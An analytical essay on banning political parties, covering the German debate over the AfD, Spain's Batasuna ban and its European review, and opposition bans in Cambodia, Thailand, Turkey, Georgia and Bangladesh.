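The AfD's lawyer, Ralf Höcker, said that a few crazed members were not enough to ban a party, and that a ban was now off the table. His statement goes further than the ruling. As quoted in news.at's *Gutachten*, the judges were sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order. They doubted only that this shaped the party enough to give it an anti-constitutional tendency overall. They were ruling provisionally on an intelligence agency's label, after a summary examination, and their view does not bind the Constitutional Court.

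The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a legal campaign group, tried to supply the missing evidence in June 2026. According to DW's *German lawyers* (2026), its team spent a year examining about 2.9 million social media posts, 55,000 press releases and 77,000 parliamentary documents. The GFF concluded that the AfD was "demonstrably unconstitutional" and that a ban application could succeed.

The GFF argues first that the AfD divides Germans into classes by ancestry, as the NPD did. The 2017 judgment is a clear precedent for this argument. But the AfD, unlike the NPD, officially disowns the idea, and in 2021 its leaders signed a declaration that all citizens belong to the German people whatever their origins. Judges don't have to take such a declaration at face value, since covert aims count, but they need evidence that the party intends something else. Bijan Moini, who led the project, accepts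 that the decisive point is whether the AfD intends to put its idea of the people into practice.

Moini also argues that the AfD wants to suppress its opponents. Alice Weidel, now its co-leader, promised in 2019 to make sure that Angela Merkel, then chancellor, ended up in court. Another AfD politician looked forward to the day when "a feisty justice minister and a feisty prosecutor" would deal with Merkel and her successor. Politicians elsewhere also threaten to prosecute rivals, some of whom have committed crimes, but Moini replies that the AfD wants to punish political decisions, on matters such as migration and the pandemic. If he is right, this threatens elections more directly than anything the AfD says about minarets, but the Court has never banned a party on this ground.

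The findings on the party's internal discipline may be the most useful part of the report for the Cologne judges' question. The GFF found that no current within the AfD still publicly and consistently opposes the radicals. The party often expels members, but not those who stand out for anti-constitutional positions, among whom the GFF counts Weidel herself. This is better evidence about the whole party than a long list of quotations, because searching millions of posts would turn up ugly ones from almost any large party.

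Weidel dismissed the report because the GFF had used an AI system, Claude Opus, to analyse some of the statements. The GFF said a human had checked the results. A court would have to read the statements itself, so whether they are typical matters much more than the choice of software.

If the GFF is right about the first step, then on the evidence so far the AfD probably meets the second and clearly meets the third. It is still uncertain whether the GFF is right, and the main hearing in Cologne does not begin until 10 March 2027.

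### The Saxony-Anhalt election and the Bundesrat

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state whose intelligence service has classified the local branch as extremist since 2023. Yeni Şafak's *AfD wins Saxony-Anhalt poll with record 43.8% but lacks majority* calls it the party's strongest result in any German state. The AfD got 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. The four parties that refuse to work with it also have 39, and the remaining five belong to the BSW, a left-wing populist party that hasn't joined their boycott. If two ballots for state premier fail, a plurality is enough in the third. The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund the AfD's first state premier.

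The day after the election, Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed that the federal and state governments set up a working group to examine a ban and other legal options. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Wüst wagt sich beim AfD-Verbot vor* reports that the audience was silent until he pointed out that no CDU politician had said this in public before. Wüst did not expect the AfD to discredit itself in office, because state governments appoint the heads of police forces and courts.

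Other conservatives disagreed. Friedrich Merz, the CDU chancellor, had said in 2025 that a ban smelled too much of eliminating political competitors. Boris Rhein, the CDU premier of Hesse, warned after Wüst's proposal that a case could take years and still fail. According to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, the Bavarian premier Markus Söder feared a ban would make martyrs of the AfD, and the jurist Frauke Rostalski argued that it would damage trust in the state without resolving the concerns that attract voters to the party. In a poll from May, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

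Merz's worry is reasonable, but Germany's procedure partly addresses it, because six judges would have to agree with the politicians who applied for a ban. Rhein's worry is harder to address, because the second NPD case took more than three years and the AfD could present a failed application as proof of its good conduct. Söder and Rostalski are predicting how voters would behave, and studies of past bans are a better guide to that than how confident either side is.

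Supporters often describe applying for a ban as a duty. Georg Maier, Thuringia's interior minister and a Social Democrat (SPD), told the radio station Deutschlandfunk (*Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung*, 2026) that he couldn't be completely certain of success but that the constitution required the attempt. This overstates the law, since the Constitutional Court has long left the choice to the political judgement of those who may apply. But it is a fair reply to the claim that applying is undemocratic, because the Basic Law provides for such applications.

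In August Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the SPD defence minister, called for a ban limited to the AfD's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The Court can limit a ban to an organisationally independent part of a party. With a partial ban, the applicants would not have to prove that these branches represent the whole AfD, which would avoid some of the difficulty in Cologne. But the federal party, its leaders and most of its deputies would remain.

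Neither the Bundestag nor the Bundesrat has yet had a majority for applying to ban the AfD. In January 2025, only 124 of the 733 members of the Bundestag supported an application. Bremen's interior minister, Eva Högl of the SPD, therefore wants to go through the Bundesrat, according to Presse Augsburg's *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen*. In October, the sociologist Gerald Knaus said supporters were three votes short there, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

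According to taz's *Eine AfD-Regierung?*, none of the more than 80 agenda items concerned the AfD when Germany's interior ministers met in Hamburg at the start of December. The SPD held seven of the sixteen state interior ministries, and its ministers pressed for a working group. Brandenburg's interior minister, Jan Redmann of the CDU, objected that the courts had not even confirmed the extremist label for the national party, which he called the first step. Article 21 does not require this step, but a ban application would be harder to defend in public without the label. The meeting ended without a joint decision, according to the headline of news.de's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*.

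They had agreed on a more modest step in September, when they gave up their rule of unanimity. Decisions now need the votes of only thirteen of the sixteen state ministers, so a single AfD minister couldn't block one. The news agency dpa reports in *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* that the Bundestag had also passed a bill that lets the federal government restrict intelligence cooperation with a state if important security interests are at risk. These measures take nothing away from voters, but they only limit the damage an AfD state government could do to others.

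### Too small to ban, then too large

Since 2017 the Court has refused to ban a party that can't succeed. A party that can succeed has many voters, and the more it has, the more a ban looks like an attack on democracy. The period in which a ban is both lawful and tolerable may therefore be short.

The SRP fell within it. It had just won 11 per cent in one state, its leaders hardly hid their neo-Nazi views, and the government applied for a ban within months. The AfD began in 2013 as a party of economists and conservatives opposed to the euro, and became more radical as it grew. An application to ban it in its early years would have failed for lack of evidence about its aims. That evidence is much stronger now, but up to 29 per cent of voters nationally support the party.

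The KPD standard would allow an earlier ban, but it would also let judges ban parties that threaten nobody. Cutting off a party's funds is milder because voters can still choose the party, and the Court can do it before the party has any prospect of success. But it requires the same proof of the party's aims, so it would not have helped much against a party that changed gradually.

A ban on the whole AfD would also change every parliament in which it sits. Felor Badenberg, Berlin's CDU justice minister, said in *Maier und Badenberg offen für AfD-Verbot in Thüringen* (2025), a dts news agency report, that all its deputies would lose their seats at once, from the state parliaments to the European Parliament. Maier called this open-heart surgery on democracy and thought that some parliaments would need new elections. In Saxony-Anhalt, the CDU and SPD together won 26.5 per cent of the vote. If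 the AfD's 39 deputies were not replaced, those two parties would hold 23 of the remaining 44 seats and could govern alone. New elections would avoid that result, but the AfD's voters, more than two fifths of those who voted in September, would have to choose another party.

Kelsen's objection is much stronger against banning a party of the AfD's size than it was against banning the SRP. Waiting also has a practical disadvantage. A state government led by the AfD would have votes in the Bundesrat, where a ban application might start, and its interior minister would supervise one of the intelligence services that have been collecting evidence against the party.

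## Spain's 2002 party law, the Batasuna ban and the European test

In Spain a party may have almost any aim, and judges deciding whether to ban it look at how it pursues its aims. German judges have to decide what a party's aims are and whether it might achieve them before they can ban it.

The difference follows from the 1978 constitution, which has no eternity clause. Under Article 168, Spaniards can replace the whole text if two thirds of each chamber vote for it, a newly elected parliament approves it by the same majority, and voters ratify it in a referendum. A party that wants a republic or Basque independence is seeking a change Spain could lawfully adopt, so it is hard to call the aim itself unconstitutional.

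However, Herri Batasuna, a Basque party that first stood for election in 1979, gave political support to the far-left separatist group ETA, let it use party premises and helped to single out targets. ETA murdered more than 800 people, according to Lluís Subiela's article in *Das Parteiverbot in Deutschland und Europa* (2024), a special issue of the German journal MIP. ETA widened its attacks and harassment in the 1990s, and politicians came to think that the criminal law on unlawful associations was not enough.

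### Grounds and procedure under Organic Law 6/2002

Parliament passed a new law on political parties in June 2002. The preamble, in BOE's *Ley Orgánica 6/2002, de 27 de junio, de Partidos Políticos* (2002), accepts any political goal as long as nobody pursues it through activity that violates democratic principles or citizens' basic rights. Under Article 9(2), a party becomes illegal if it seeks to damage or destroy the system of freedoms or democracy by doing one of the following repeatedly and seriously:

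- systematically violating basic rights, by promoting, justifying or excusing attacks on people's lives, or their persecution for reasons such as ideology, religion or race;
- encouraging or legitimising violence as a political method;
- giving political support to terrorist organisations that aim to overthrow the constitutional order or seriously disturb public peace.

Article 9(3) lists nine kinds of behaviour that count towards these grounds when they recur or accumulate. They include excusing terrorism, using its symbols, honouring terrorists, and regularly nominating people convicted of terrorism who have not publicly renounced it. Much of this is speech, so the law separates conduct from ideas less clearly than its preamble suggests.

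Only the government or the public prosecutor can apply for a ban on these grounds, but the government must apply if either chamber of parliament asks it to. A special chamber of the Supreme Court decides. Its members are the Court's president, the heads of its divisions, and the longest-serving and newest judge from each division, which makes it difficult to pick judges for a particular case. The party has 20 days to answer the application, and the judges have 20 days to rule once the final arguments are in. The ruling can be appealed only to the Constitutional Court, and only over fundamental rights. A party can also be outlawed for lacking internal democracy, but Subiela reports that nobody has used this ground because it is too vague.

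The Basque regional government, led by moderate nationalists, challenged the law, arguing that it introduced militant democracy and forced parties to accept the existing system. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 12 March 2003. It agreed that the constitution does not allow militant democracy in the sense of a duty to support the established order. Such a duty, it reasoned, would require an unamendable core, which Spain's constitution lacks. But it held that the law only requires parties to respect constitutional values in what they do. It also read the law narrowly, so that the nine kinds of behaviour count only if they also meet one of the general grounds in Article 9(2).

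The Court's answer depends on its strict definition of militant democracy. In Loewenstein's wider sense, Spain does practise it. The distinction still matters in practice because a Spanish party can become legal again by changing its methods, without giving up its goal.

### The case against Batasuna

By 2002 the movement had used three party names. In 1997 the Supreme Court sent all 23 members of Herri Batasuna's national leadership to prison for collaborating with ETA. Their colleagues set up Euskal Herritarrok in 1998 and Batasuna in 2001. The new law took effect on 29 June 2002. On 4 August an ETA bomb in the resort of Santa Pola killed two people, one of them a six-year-old girl, and Batasuna refused to condemn the attack. Later that month the lower house asked the government to seek a ban, and on 2 September the government and the prosecutor applied to have all three parties dissolved.

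The Supreme Court unanimously dissolved the three parties on 27 March 2003. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009) summarises the Supreme Court's reasoning, which had two parts. The Supreme Court first found that the three were really one party, controlled by ETA. It relied on their shared leaders and premises, on evidence that an ETA satellite group called KAS had helped choose the leaders, and on an internal KAS document that described work in elected institutions as serving the armed struggle.

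The judges then listed what the movement had done since the law took effect, because earlier acts could not justify a ban. All the dated incidents fell within eight weeks. Batasuna's leaders headed a rally in San Sebastián where people shouted "long live ETA military". Two towns the movement governed made ETA members honorary citizens. Other items were much weaker, such as the party's refusal to join a regional parliamentary committee on victims of terrorism. The judges also treated the party's systematic silence about attacks as tacit acceptance of them.

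Batasuna responded to the incidents one by one. It said courts had acquitted its spokesman, Arnaldo Otegi, of making terrorist threats over one of the statements, and had acquitted the participants in a demonstration for ETA members living in Venezuela. Some of the evidence came only from newspaper reports. The party also objected that the president of the Supreme Court, who had drafted the judgment, headed the judicial council that had approved the bill.

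Several of these replies are good, and a party that had only said such things over one summer would have had a strong case for staying legal. The link to ETA weakened that case, and most of the evidence for it was older than the law. In practice, judges interpreted eight weeks of conduct in light of more than twenty years of history. The Constitutional Court allowed this in January 2004, when it unanimously rejected the parties' complaints. It held that judges may use a party's history to interpret its recent conduct, though not as a ground for the ban.

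### Excluding the successors

A ban achieves little if the same people can register a new party the next day. The 2002 law therefore presumes that a party continuing a banned one is fraudulent. It also amended the election law to cover "groupings of electors", which are lists that citizens can put forward without a party. Judges decide whether a list continues a banned party by comparing structures, people and funding, and by considering whether the new group is willing to support violence.

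Before the local elections of May 2003, the Supreme Court struck out more than 200 lists as successors to Batasuna, and the Constitutional Court restored 16 of them. The following year the courts excluded another list, Herritarren Zerrenda, from the European elections.

The movement then turned to parties that already existed. In 2005 the almost unknown Communist Party of the Basque Homelands won about 12 per cent of the vote and nine seats in the Basque parliament, with Batasuna's backing. The Supreme Court banned it in 2008, together with Basque Nationalist Action (ANV), a party founded in 1930. Law and Pluralism's *Eusko Abertzale Ekintza Accion Nacionalista Vasca v. Spain* attributes ANV's ban to its political and financial collaboration with Batasuna.

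Each of these steps followed logically from the first ban, but together they restricted many more people. Candidates who had committed no crime could lose the chance to stand because of who else was on their list or who had organised it.

### How the European Court tests a ban

Herri Batasuna and Batasuna complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Spain had violated their freedom of association, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. Seven judges unanimously rejected the complaint on 30 June 2009. They applied a test with these steps:

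1. **Legal basis.** The ban must rest on a law that is accessible and precise enough for a party to foresee the consequences of its conduct.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The state must be pursuing an aim that Article 11 allows, such as public safety or the rights of others.
3. **Pressing social need.** There must be plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent. The acts and speeches attributable to the party must also, taken together, give a clear picture of a model of society incompatible with democracy.
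4. **Proportionality.** The ban must not be excessive for the aim.

The third step comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, an Islamist party, won the most seats in Turkey's 1995 election and led a coalition government for about a year. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 for acting against secularism. Lexploria, a legal research service, lists whether leaders' statements can be attributed to the whole party as a separate point in its summary. The judges in the Batasuna case considered this question as part of their overall assessment of the party.

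Seventeen judges upheld the dissolution of Refah. They found that its leaders wanted to introduce sharia and a separate legal system for each religious community, and had been ambiguous about using force. Refah could reply that it had introduced neither while in government. The judges held that a state need not wait for a party to take power and begin carrying out such a plan if the danger is sufficiently established and imminent. This adds a requirement of evidence to Loewenstein's argument, and judges must still predict what a party would do.

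The Venice Commission had proposed a narrower rule in guidelines it adopted in December 1999. They would allow bans only for parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. A party that seeks to change the constitution peacefully should stay legal, and no party should be held responsible for individual members' conduct that it did not authorise. Before asking for a ban, a government should also consider whether the party is a real danger and whether milder measures would be enough. The guidelines do not bind courts. Refah's dissolution is hard to reconcile with them because so much of the case concerned its policies, but the Batasuna ban fits them fairly well.

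Spain's Supreme Court had also used *Refah*, which the Grand Chamber delivered six weeks before the Spanish court's own ruling on Batasuna. The Spanish court inferred from the judgment that parties have a duty to distance themselves from ambiguous messages about violence.

The parties in the Batasuna case complained that Spain wanted to eliminate Basque separatism, but the European Court of Human Rights pointed out that other separatist parties operated freely. It accepted that silence can show a party's position as clearly as open support, but stressed that Batasuna's silence was only part of a series of acts. The judgment is weakest on proportionality. The parties had complained that the law offered no sanction short of dissolution, and the Court replied in a single paragraph that the threat was considerable and the ban therefore proportionate. The fourth step thus does little more than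 repeat the third, and leaves open whether Spain could have cut the party's funding or prosecuted its leaders instead.

On the same day, the Court upheld the exclusion of the successor lists in two judgments that Letnar Cernic (2010) discusses. In *El Tribunal Europeo de Derechos Humanos avala la ilegalización de Batasuna*, Vírgala Foruria (2010) welcomed the three rulings as strengthening Spanish democracy. Otegi called them "very bad news" but conceded that Spain had won a political battle, according to an AFP report reposted as *Strasbourg Upholds Spain's Apartheid* (2009).

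### Sortu and the way back

Over the next few months, Otegi and his allies persuaded most of the movement to commit to exclusively peaceful means. In February 2011 they applied to register a new party, Sortu, whose statutes expressly rejected violence, including ETA's. The Supreme Court refused the registration by nine votes to seven, treating Sortu as Batasuna under another name.

The Constitutional Court reversed this on 20 June 2012 by six votes to five. Subiela explains that the court found it sufficient that Sortu's statutes and founding declarations rejected violence. It was reasonable to suspect that Sortu was insincere, since the same people had set up successor parties before. But if judges had refused to believe any promise from former Batasuna members, the law would have punished them for their past and given them no reason to change.

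ETA had already ended its campaign on 20 October 2011, and it dissolved itself in 2018. Sortu became the main force in EH Bildu, a coalition of left-wing pro-independence parties. EH Bildu won about a quarter of the vote in the Basque election of 2012, and in 2024 it tied with the moderate Basque Nationalist Party, with 27 seats each. Its abstention in the national parliament helped the Socialist leader Pedro Sánchez form a government in January 2020, and its deputies voted for him in November 2023.

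EH Bildu nominated 44people with convictions for ETA-related crimes for the 2023 local elections. After public outrage, the seven convicted of killings promised not to take their seats. Some conservatives called for a new ban. Regularly nominating unrepentant terrorists is one of the nine behaviours in Article 9(3), but the general grounds would be hard to prove without an active terrorist group.

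In January 2024 the far-right party Vox tried to extend the law to ideas by proposing a ban on parties that threaten the unity of Spain, even if the threat is only in their programmes. Subiela considers this clearly unconstitutional, because parties may advocate independence peacefully. The conservative People's Party wanted courts to be able to dissolve parties responsible for illegal referendums or declarations of independence. That proposal concerned conduct, but he thinks dissolution would be disproportionate when the people responsible already face punishment. Parliament rejected both proposals.

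### Did the ban help to end ETA?

Subiela argues that the ban, along with other measures, helped end terrorism. Batasuna had given ETA legitimacy, premises, money and jobs, including jobs in public institutions, and the ban cut these off. It also changed the movement's incentives, because Batasuna's politicians had been able to sit in town halls while ETA went on killing, but after 2003 they lost their own careers because of ETA's violence. Sortu's statutes support this explanation, since they were written to meet the law's demands. The timing also fits, as the turn to peaceful means came soon after the Strasbourg ruling had closed the last legal route.

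But Batasuna's politicians would have had reasons to break with violence even if they had kept their party. Spanish and French police were defeating ETA at the same time, arresting one group of leaders after another. ETA had killed more than 20 people in 2000, but it killed nobody in 2004 or 2005. Voters had also begun to punish the movement before the ban. Its share of the vote in Basque elections fell from about 18 per cent in 1998, during a ceasefire, to 10 per cent in 2001, after ETA had resumed killing. In December 2006, during another ceasefire, ETA bombed Madrid's airport and killed two people, which wrecked its talks with the government and angered many of its own sympathisers.

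In Northern Ireland, Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had been legal since 1974, and the IRA still ended its campaign. A ban is therefore not necessary to move a party of this kind away from violence. But the British and Irish governments offered a share of power and early release for prisoners, which Spain did not, so the ban may have had some of the effect in Spain that these concessions had in Northern Ireland.

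The ban's effect on voters is easier to establish. In the Basque election of March 2009, about 100,000 people cast invalid ballots, most of them for a list the courts had excluded. The Socialists and the People's Party won 38 of the 75 seats and installed the region's first non-nationalist premier since it regained self-government. With nearly 9 per cent of the vote, the excluded list would probably have won enough seats to prevent that majority. The moderate nationalists, who had nothing to do with ETA, lost the government partly because of the ban.

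The known sequence of events fits both accounts, and we can't know what would have happened without the ban. The most plausible view is that policing made ETA's campaign hopeless, and that the ban made its political allies less willing to wait for ETA to admit it. The state sometimes undermined that effect. Police arrested Otegi in October 2009, while he was arguing for peaceful means, and he stayed in prison until 2016 for trying to rebuild Batasuna's leadership on ETA's orders. The European Court later ruled that the judges at his trial had not appeared impartial.

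## Party bans used to remove the opposition

The parties that Germany and Spain banned had no realistic chance of winning a national election. In other countries, the target has often been the government's main rival, and once it was the governing party. Landau and Dixon count bans on opposition parties as a form of abusive judicial review.

### Cambodia

The Cambodia National Rescue Party (CNRP) won about 44 per cent of the vote in the 2013 parliamentary election against Prime Minister Hun Sen, who had been in power since 1985. It did almost as well in the local elections of June 2017. That September police arrested its leader, Kem Sokha, for treason. The main public evidence was an old video in which he told supporters in Australia that Americans had advised him on political strategy. The Interior Ministry then asked the Supreme Court to dissolve the party, accusing it of plotting with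 foreigners to overthrow the government. Parliament had widened the grounds for dissolution earlier that year.

The Court heard the case and dissolved the party on the same day, 16 November 2017. It also barred 118 of the party's politicians from politics for five years. The presiding judge, Dith Munty, sat on a senior committee of Hun Sen's party, and Hun Sen had publicly offered odds of 100 to 1 on dissolution. No court convicted Kem Sokha of the supposed plot until 2023.

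At the next election, in July 2018, Hun Sen's party won all 125 seats. Many of the CNRP's supporters later moved to the Candlelight Party, but the election commission kept it out of the 2023 election because it could not produce an original registration document.

### Thailand

In Thailand the Election Commission asks the Constitutional Court to dissolve a party, and the court decides. Neither body takes orders from the elected government, but the army, which seized power in 2014, has had considerable influence over both. The junta's appointees wrote the 2017 constitution, and the junta chose the first Senate under it. That Senate approved new judges for the court and new election commissioners.

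Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved three notable parties in just over five years. It dissolved Thai Raksa Chart, an ally of the exiled former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, in March 2019, 17 days before the election. The party had nominated the king's elder sister for prime minister, which the judges held was hostile to the constitutional monarchy. Future Forward, a new party popular with the young, came third in that election with about 18 per cent of the vote. The Court dissolved it in February 2020 by seven votes to two because its leader had lent it 191 million baht, which the judges treated as an illegal donation.

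Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, won the 2023 election with 38 per cent of the party-list vote, but the Senate stopped its leader from becoming prime minister. The party had promised to soften section 112 of the criminal code, under which insulting the monarchy carries up to 15 years in prison. In January 2024 the Court held unanimously that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the system of government. The Court dissolved the party in August and barred its executives from politics for ten years.

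The reasoning in that case is much worse than in the loan case, where the party had arguably broken a rule. In MIP's special issue on party bans, the German jurist Uwe Volkmann answers Kelsen by separating the subjects of politics from the rules for deciding them. A party that wants to compete must accept the rules, as a player must accept the rules of a game. The Thai judges treated a subject of politics, the penalty for an insult, as one of the rules.

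Move Forward's remaining deputies founded the People's Party within two days. In September 2025, after the Court removed another prime minister, they helped elect the conservative Anutin Charnvirakul in return for an early election. The People's Party came second to Anutin's party in that election, in February 2026. Thai voters therefore kept a party close to the one they preferred, but lost its best-known leaders twice in five years. The anti-corruption commission has also pursued 44 politicians who signed the bill on section 112, for an ethics offence that can bring a lifetime ban.

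### Turkey

Turkey's Constitutional Court had already dissolved Refah and its successor when the chief prosecutor asked it in March 2008 to close the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) and ban 71 politicians, including Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The prosecutor accused the party of being a centre of anti-secular activity.

The AKP had won 46.6 per cent of the vote eight months earlier. Andrew O'Donohue and Cem Tecimer, also writing in MIP, think the prosecutor waited too long and relied on weak evidence. That evidence included an interview in which Erdoğan said Turkey could show how Islam and democracy coexist, and his statement that he was not secular as a person but had a duty to preserve the secular order.

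In July, six of the eleven judges voted to close the party, one fewer than the law required. Ten voted to cut its state funding. O'Donohue and Tecimer argue that the case convinced the AKP that it had to bring the judiciary under control, and helped it persuade voters that judges were obstructing democracy. In 2010 the party won a referendum, with 58 per cent of the vote, on a package that enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to seventeen and gave elected politicians more influence over appointments. The AKP might well have sought control of the courts anyway, but the near-ban made it much easier to present the changes as a democratic reform.

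Erdoğan later did enormous damage to Turkish democracy, so the judges who feared him were partly right. But they focused on headscarves and remarks on religion, which revealed very little about the main danger, his growing control of courts, media and prosecutors.

By 2021 the AKP's opponents faced closure instead. The chief prosecutor applied to dissolve the Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP), a left-wing, mainly Kurdish party that had won 11.7 per cent of the vote in 2018. He alleged that it was an extension of the PKK, the armed Kurdish movement, and wanted hundreds of its politicians banned. Under the current rules the president appoints twelve of the Court's fifteen judges. The Court returned the first indictment as defective but accepted a second. It froze the party's state funds in January 2023, four months before an election, and released them in March. The HDP ran its candidates under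 another party's name as a precaution. The case was still undecided when the PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband.

The Republican People's Party (CHP), Turkey's oldest party, won the local elections of 2024 with almost 38 per cent of the vote. Prosecutions and lawsuits have since weakened it without a ban. In March 2025 police arrested its presidential candidate, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, on corruption charges. In September a court removed the party's Istanbul leadership over alleged vote-buying at a party congress and put a former deputy in charge. Another suit sought to annul the 2023 congress that had elected the national leader, Özgür Özel. A court in Ankara dismissed that suit in October, though the claimants could appeal. In November Istanbul prosecutors alleged that money from corruption had financed the CHP and referred it to the chief prosecutor, who can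 apply for a party's closure. The trial of İmamoğlu and some 400 others began in March 2026.

### Georgia

Georgia's governing party, Georgian Dream, has asked the Constitutional Court to ban nearly every party that could replace it. The first version of the suit, announced in October 2025, named three parties, according to Civil Georgia's *Lelo, UNM Sue Back Georgian Dream in Constitutional Court*. Twelve days before the announcement, parliament had passed a law under which people "associated" with a banned party can lose the right to stand for election.

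DFWatch's *Georgia's opposition party ban case* (2026) reports that the suit now names five parties and that 88 members of parliament have signed it. The parties are the United National Movement (UNM), which governed until 2012, Coalition for Change, Strong Georgia–Lelo, the Federalists, and For Georgia, led by former Georgian Dream prime minister Giorgi Gakharia. Arab News' *Georgia's top court hears lawsuit to ban main opposition parties* reports that four of the five together won about 38 per cent of the vote in the 2024 election, which the opposition says was rigged.

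The applicants accuse all five parties of trying to overthrow the constitutional order by force, and accuse the UNM of also harming the country's independence and territorial integrity, according to Bulgarian National Television. Their evidence includes the parties' coalitions with one another and the parties' refusal to recognise the parliament elected in 2024. They also cite the opposition's appeals for Western sanctions, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda.

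Much of the applicants' argument borrows from respected courts. They left out smaller parties because those parties had no real prospect of entering parliament, which resembles the German rule that a party can be banned only if it might succeed. Archil Gorduladze, who speaks for Georgian Dream in the case, cites Strasbourg judgments to argue that a party can be held responsible for not distancing itself from violence, as Batasuna was. Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze says that a party's policies matter, however many voters it has, and someone who wants to ban the AfD could say the same.

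Some of the judges' questions have been fair. At a November hearing, the news site Apsny reported, Judge Eva Gotsiridze asked the UNM about demonstrators who had thrown stones and Molotov cocktails, and about an attempt to enter the presidential palace in October 2025. One UNM representative replied that the party had not taken part in the decision to hold that protest. Another said she had personally supported it because she considered the government illegitimate.

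This might justify a closer look at the UNM, but it has little to do with Lelo. DFWatch's *Georgia’s opposition turns the tables on government in party ban lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lelo showed the court past statements in which its leaders rejected revolution and called for a change of government through elections. Georgian Dream pointed to Lelo's cooperation with the other parties and its proposals for economic restrictions on Russia. The defendants have asked the judges to consider each party separately, which seems like the minimum a court should do before banning five parties at once.

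There are good reasons to doubt that these judges are independent. When the Court rejected a challenge to the 2024 election, with two judges dissenting, OC Media's *Georgia’s Constitutional Court rejects Zourabichvili and opposition appeals* noted that the Court was widely believed to be under the ruling party's control. One judge, Manana Kobakhidze, asked to withdraw from the party case and resigned when the Court refused. The man due to replace her withdrew too. European Pravda thinks both feared Western sanctions. In criticism republished by Apsny, Sandro Baramidze, a lawyer at Transparency International Georgia, says the Court's chairman, Revaz Nadaraya, skipped the evidence stage, so nobody tested the parliamentary inquiry on which the suit rests. Nadaraya also struck out questions from the defence and expelled two of its representatives.

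Closing statements were due on 15 December 2026. Sputnik Georgia, a Russian state outlet, writes that the Court has no deadline to rule after that, but the Straits Times article *Georgian court begins hearing lawsuit seeking ban on major opposition parties* gives a deadline of June 2027. The ruling cannot be appealed in Georgia.

### Bangladesh

The case for restricting Bangladesh's Awami League is much stronger. In the summer of 2024, the party's government under Sheikh Hasina used force to try to put down an uprising. United Nations investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. In May 2025, the unelected interim government of Muhammad Yunus banned the party's activities under an anti-terrorism law it had just amended. It said the ban would protect national security and the witnesses and complainants in the trials of the party and its leaders.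 The Election Commission suspended the party's registration, so the party could not stand in the February 2026 election, which its old rival, the BNP, won.

The Awami League won 48 per cent of the vote in 2008, the last election before a series of boycotted or doubtful ones. Nobody knows what it would win now. The party's *No Court, No Justice* calls the ban "a political assassination by executive fiat". The phrase is self-serving, since Hasina's own government had banned the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami under the same law four days before it fell. But ministers did impose the ban on the Awami League before any court had ruled on the party.

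The BNP government has kept the ban on the Awami League's activities. In June 2026 an adviser to the prime minister said a court would decide the party's future (BSS's *Court to decide AL’s fate as activity banning remains*, 2026). In November Home Minister Salahuddin Ahmed said a law passed in 2026 lets the International Crimes Tribunal try parties as well as people. Ajker Patrika's *Awami League will never return to politics in Bangladesh* quotes him comparing the party to the Nazis. A week earlier, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman had told parliament that the Awami League was a terrorist group and not a party (Prothom Alo's *Awami League is a terrorist group*). Activists from the uprising have asked the High Court to outlaw the party permanently (bdnews24's *July activists want Awami League outlawed as ‘terrorist group’*, 2026).

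The tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in her absence in November 2025. She is in exile in India and has announced that she will return on 16 December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Tarique Rahman Urges Citizens to Resist Banned Awami League Party* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rahman telling a rally at the start of December that boycotting the Awami League was not enough. Judges would need a lot of courage to acquit the party when the prime minister is saying this in public.

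### Telling defensive bans from repressive ones

The stated ground for a ban is a poor guide to whether the ban is repressive. Cambodia and Georgia both alleged the violent overthrow of the constitution, which almost any theory of militant democracy would accept as a reason for a ban. A weak ground, such as Move Forward's bill, can show that a ban is repressive, but a competent government will choose a more convincing one.

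Knowing who applied for a ban helps even less in judging it. Governments applied for the bans on the SRP and Batasuna, while a prosecutor the government did not control applied to close the AKP. The recent changes to the law in Cambodia and Georgia are suspicious, but Spain also used its law within months of passing it. Thailand is even more lenient than Germany toward successor parties, since Thai deputies can regroup at once under a new name, which German law forbids.

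Vote share separates the cases better. The SRP and Batasuna were small, while Move Forward, the CNRP, the AKP and the Georgian opposition each had about 38 per cent or more. But the HDP was also fairly small, and the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt would put it among the larger parties.

Three questions seem more useful:

- Could the side that wants the ban choose the judges without its opponents' agreement?
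- Did the judges test evidence about what this particular party had done or planned against other people's political rights?
- Could voters still replace the government afterwards?

Cambodia's ban fails all three tests. Georgia's case appears to fare badly on the first two, and a ban on all five parties would make the third very hard to satisfy. The SRP ban passes fairly easily. So does the Batasuna ban, except that excluding the party's successors decided who governed the Basque Country in 2009.

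Turkish prosecutors accused the HDP of the same conduct that Spain's courts had found in Batasuna's case, and the two parties had similar shares of the vote. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the evidence and the courts. In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had detained the HDP's former leader, Selahattin Demirtaş, for the ulterior purpose of stifling pluralism, which is a good reason to distrust the prosecutors' account.

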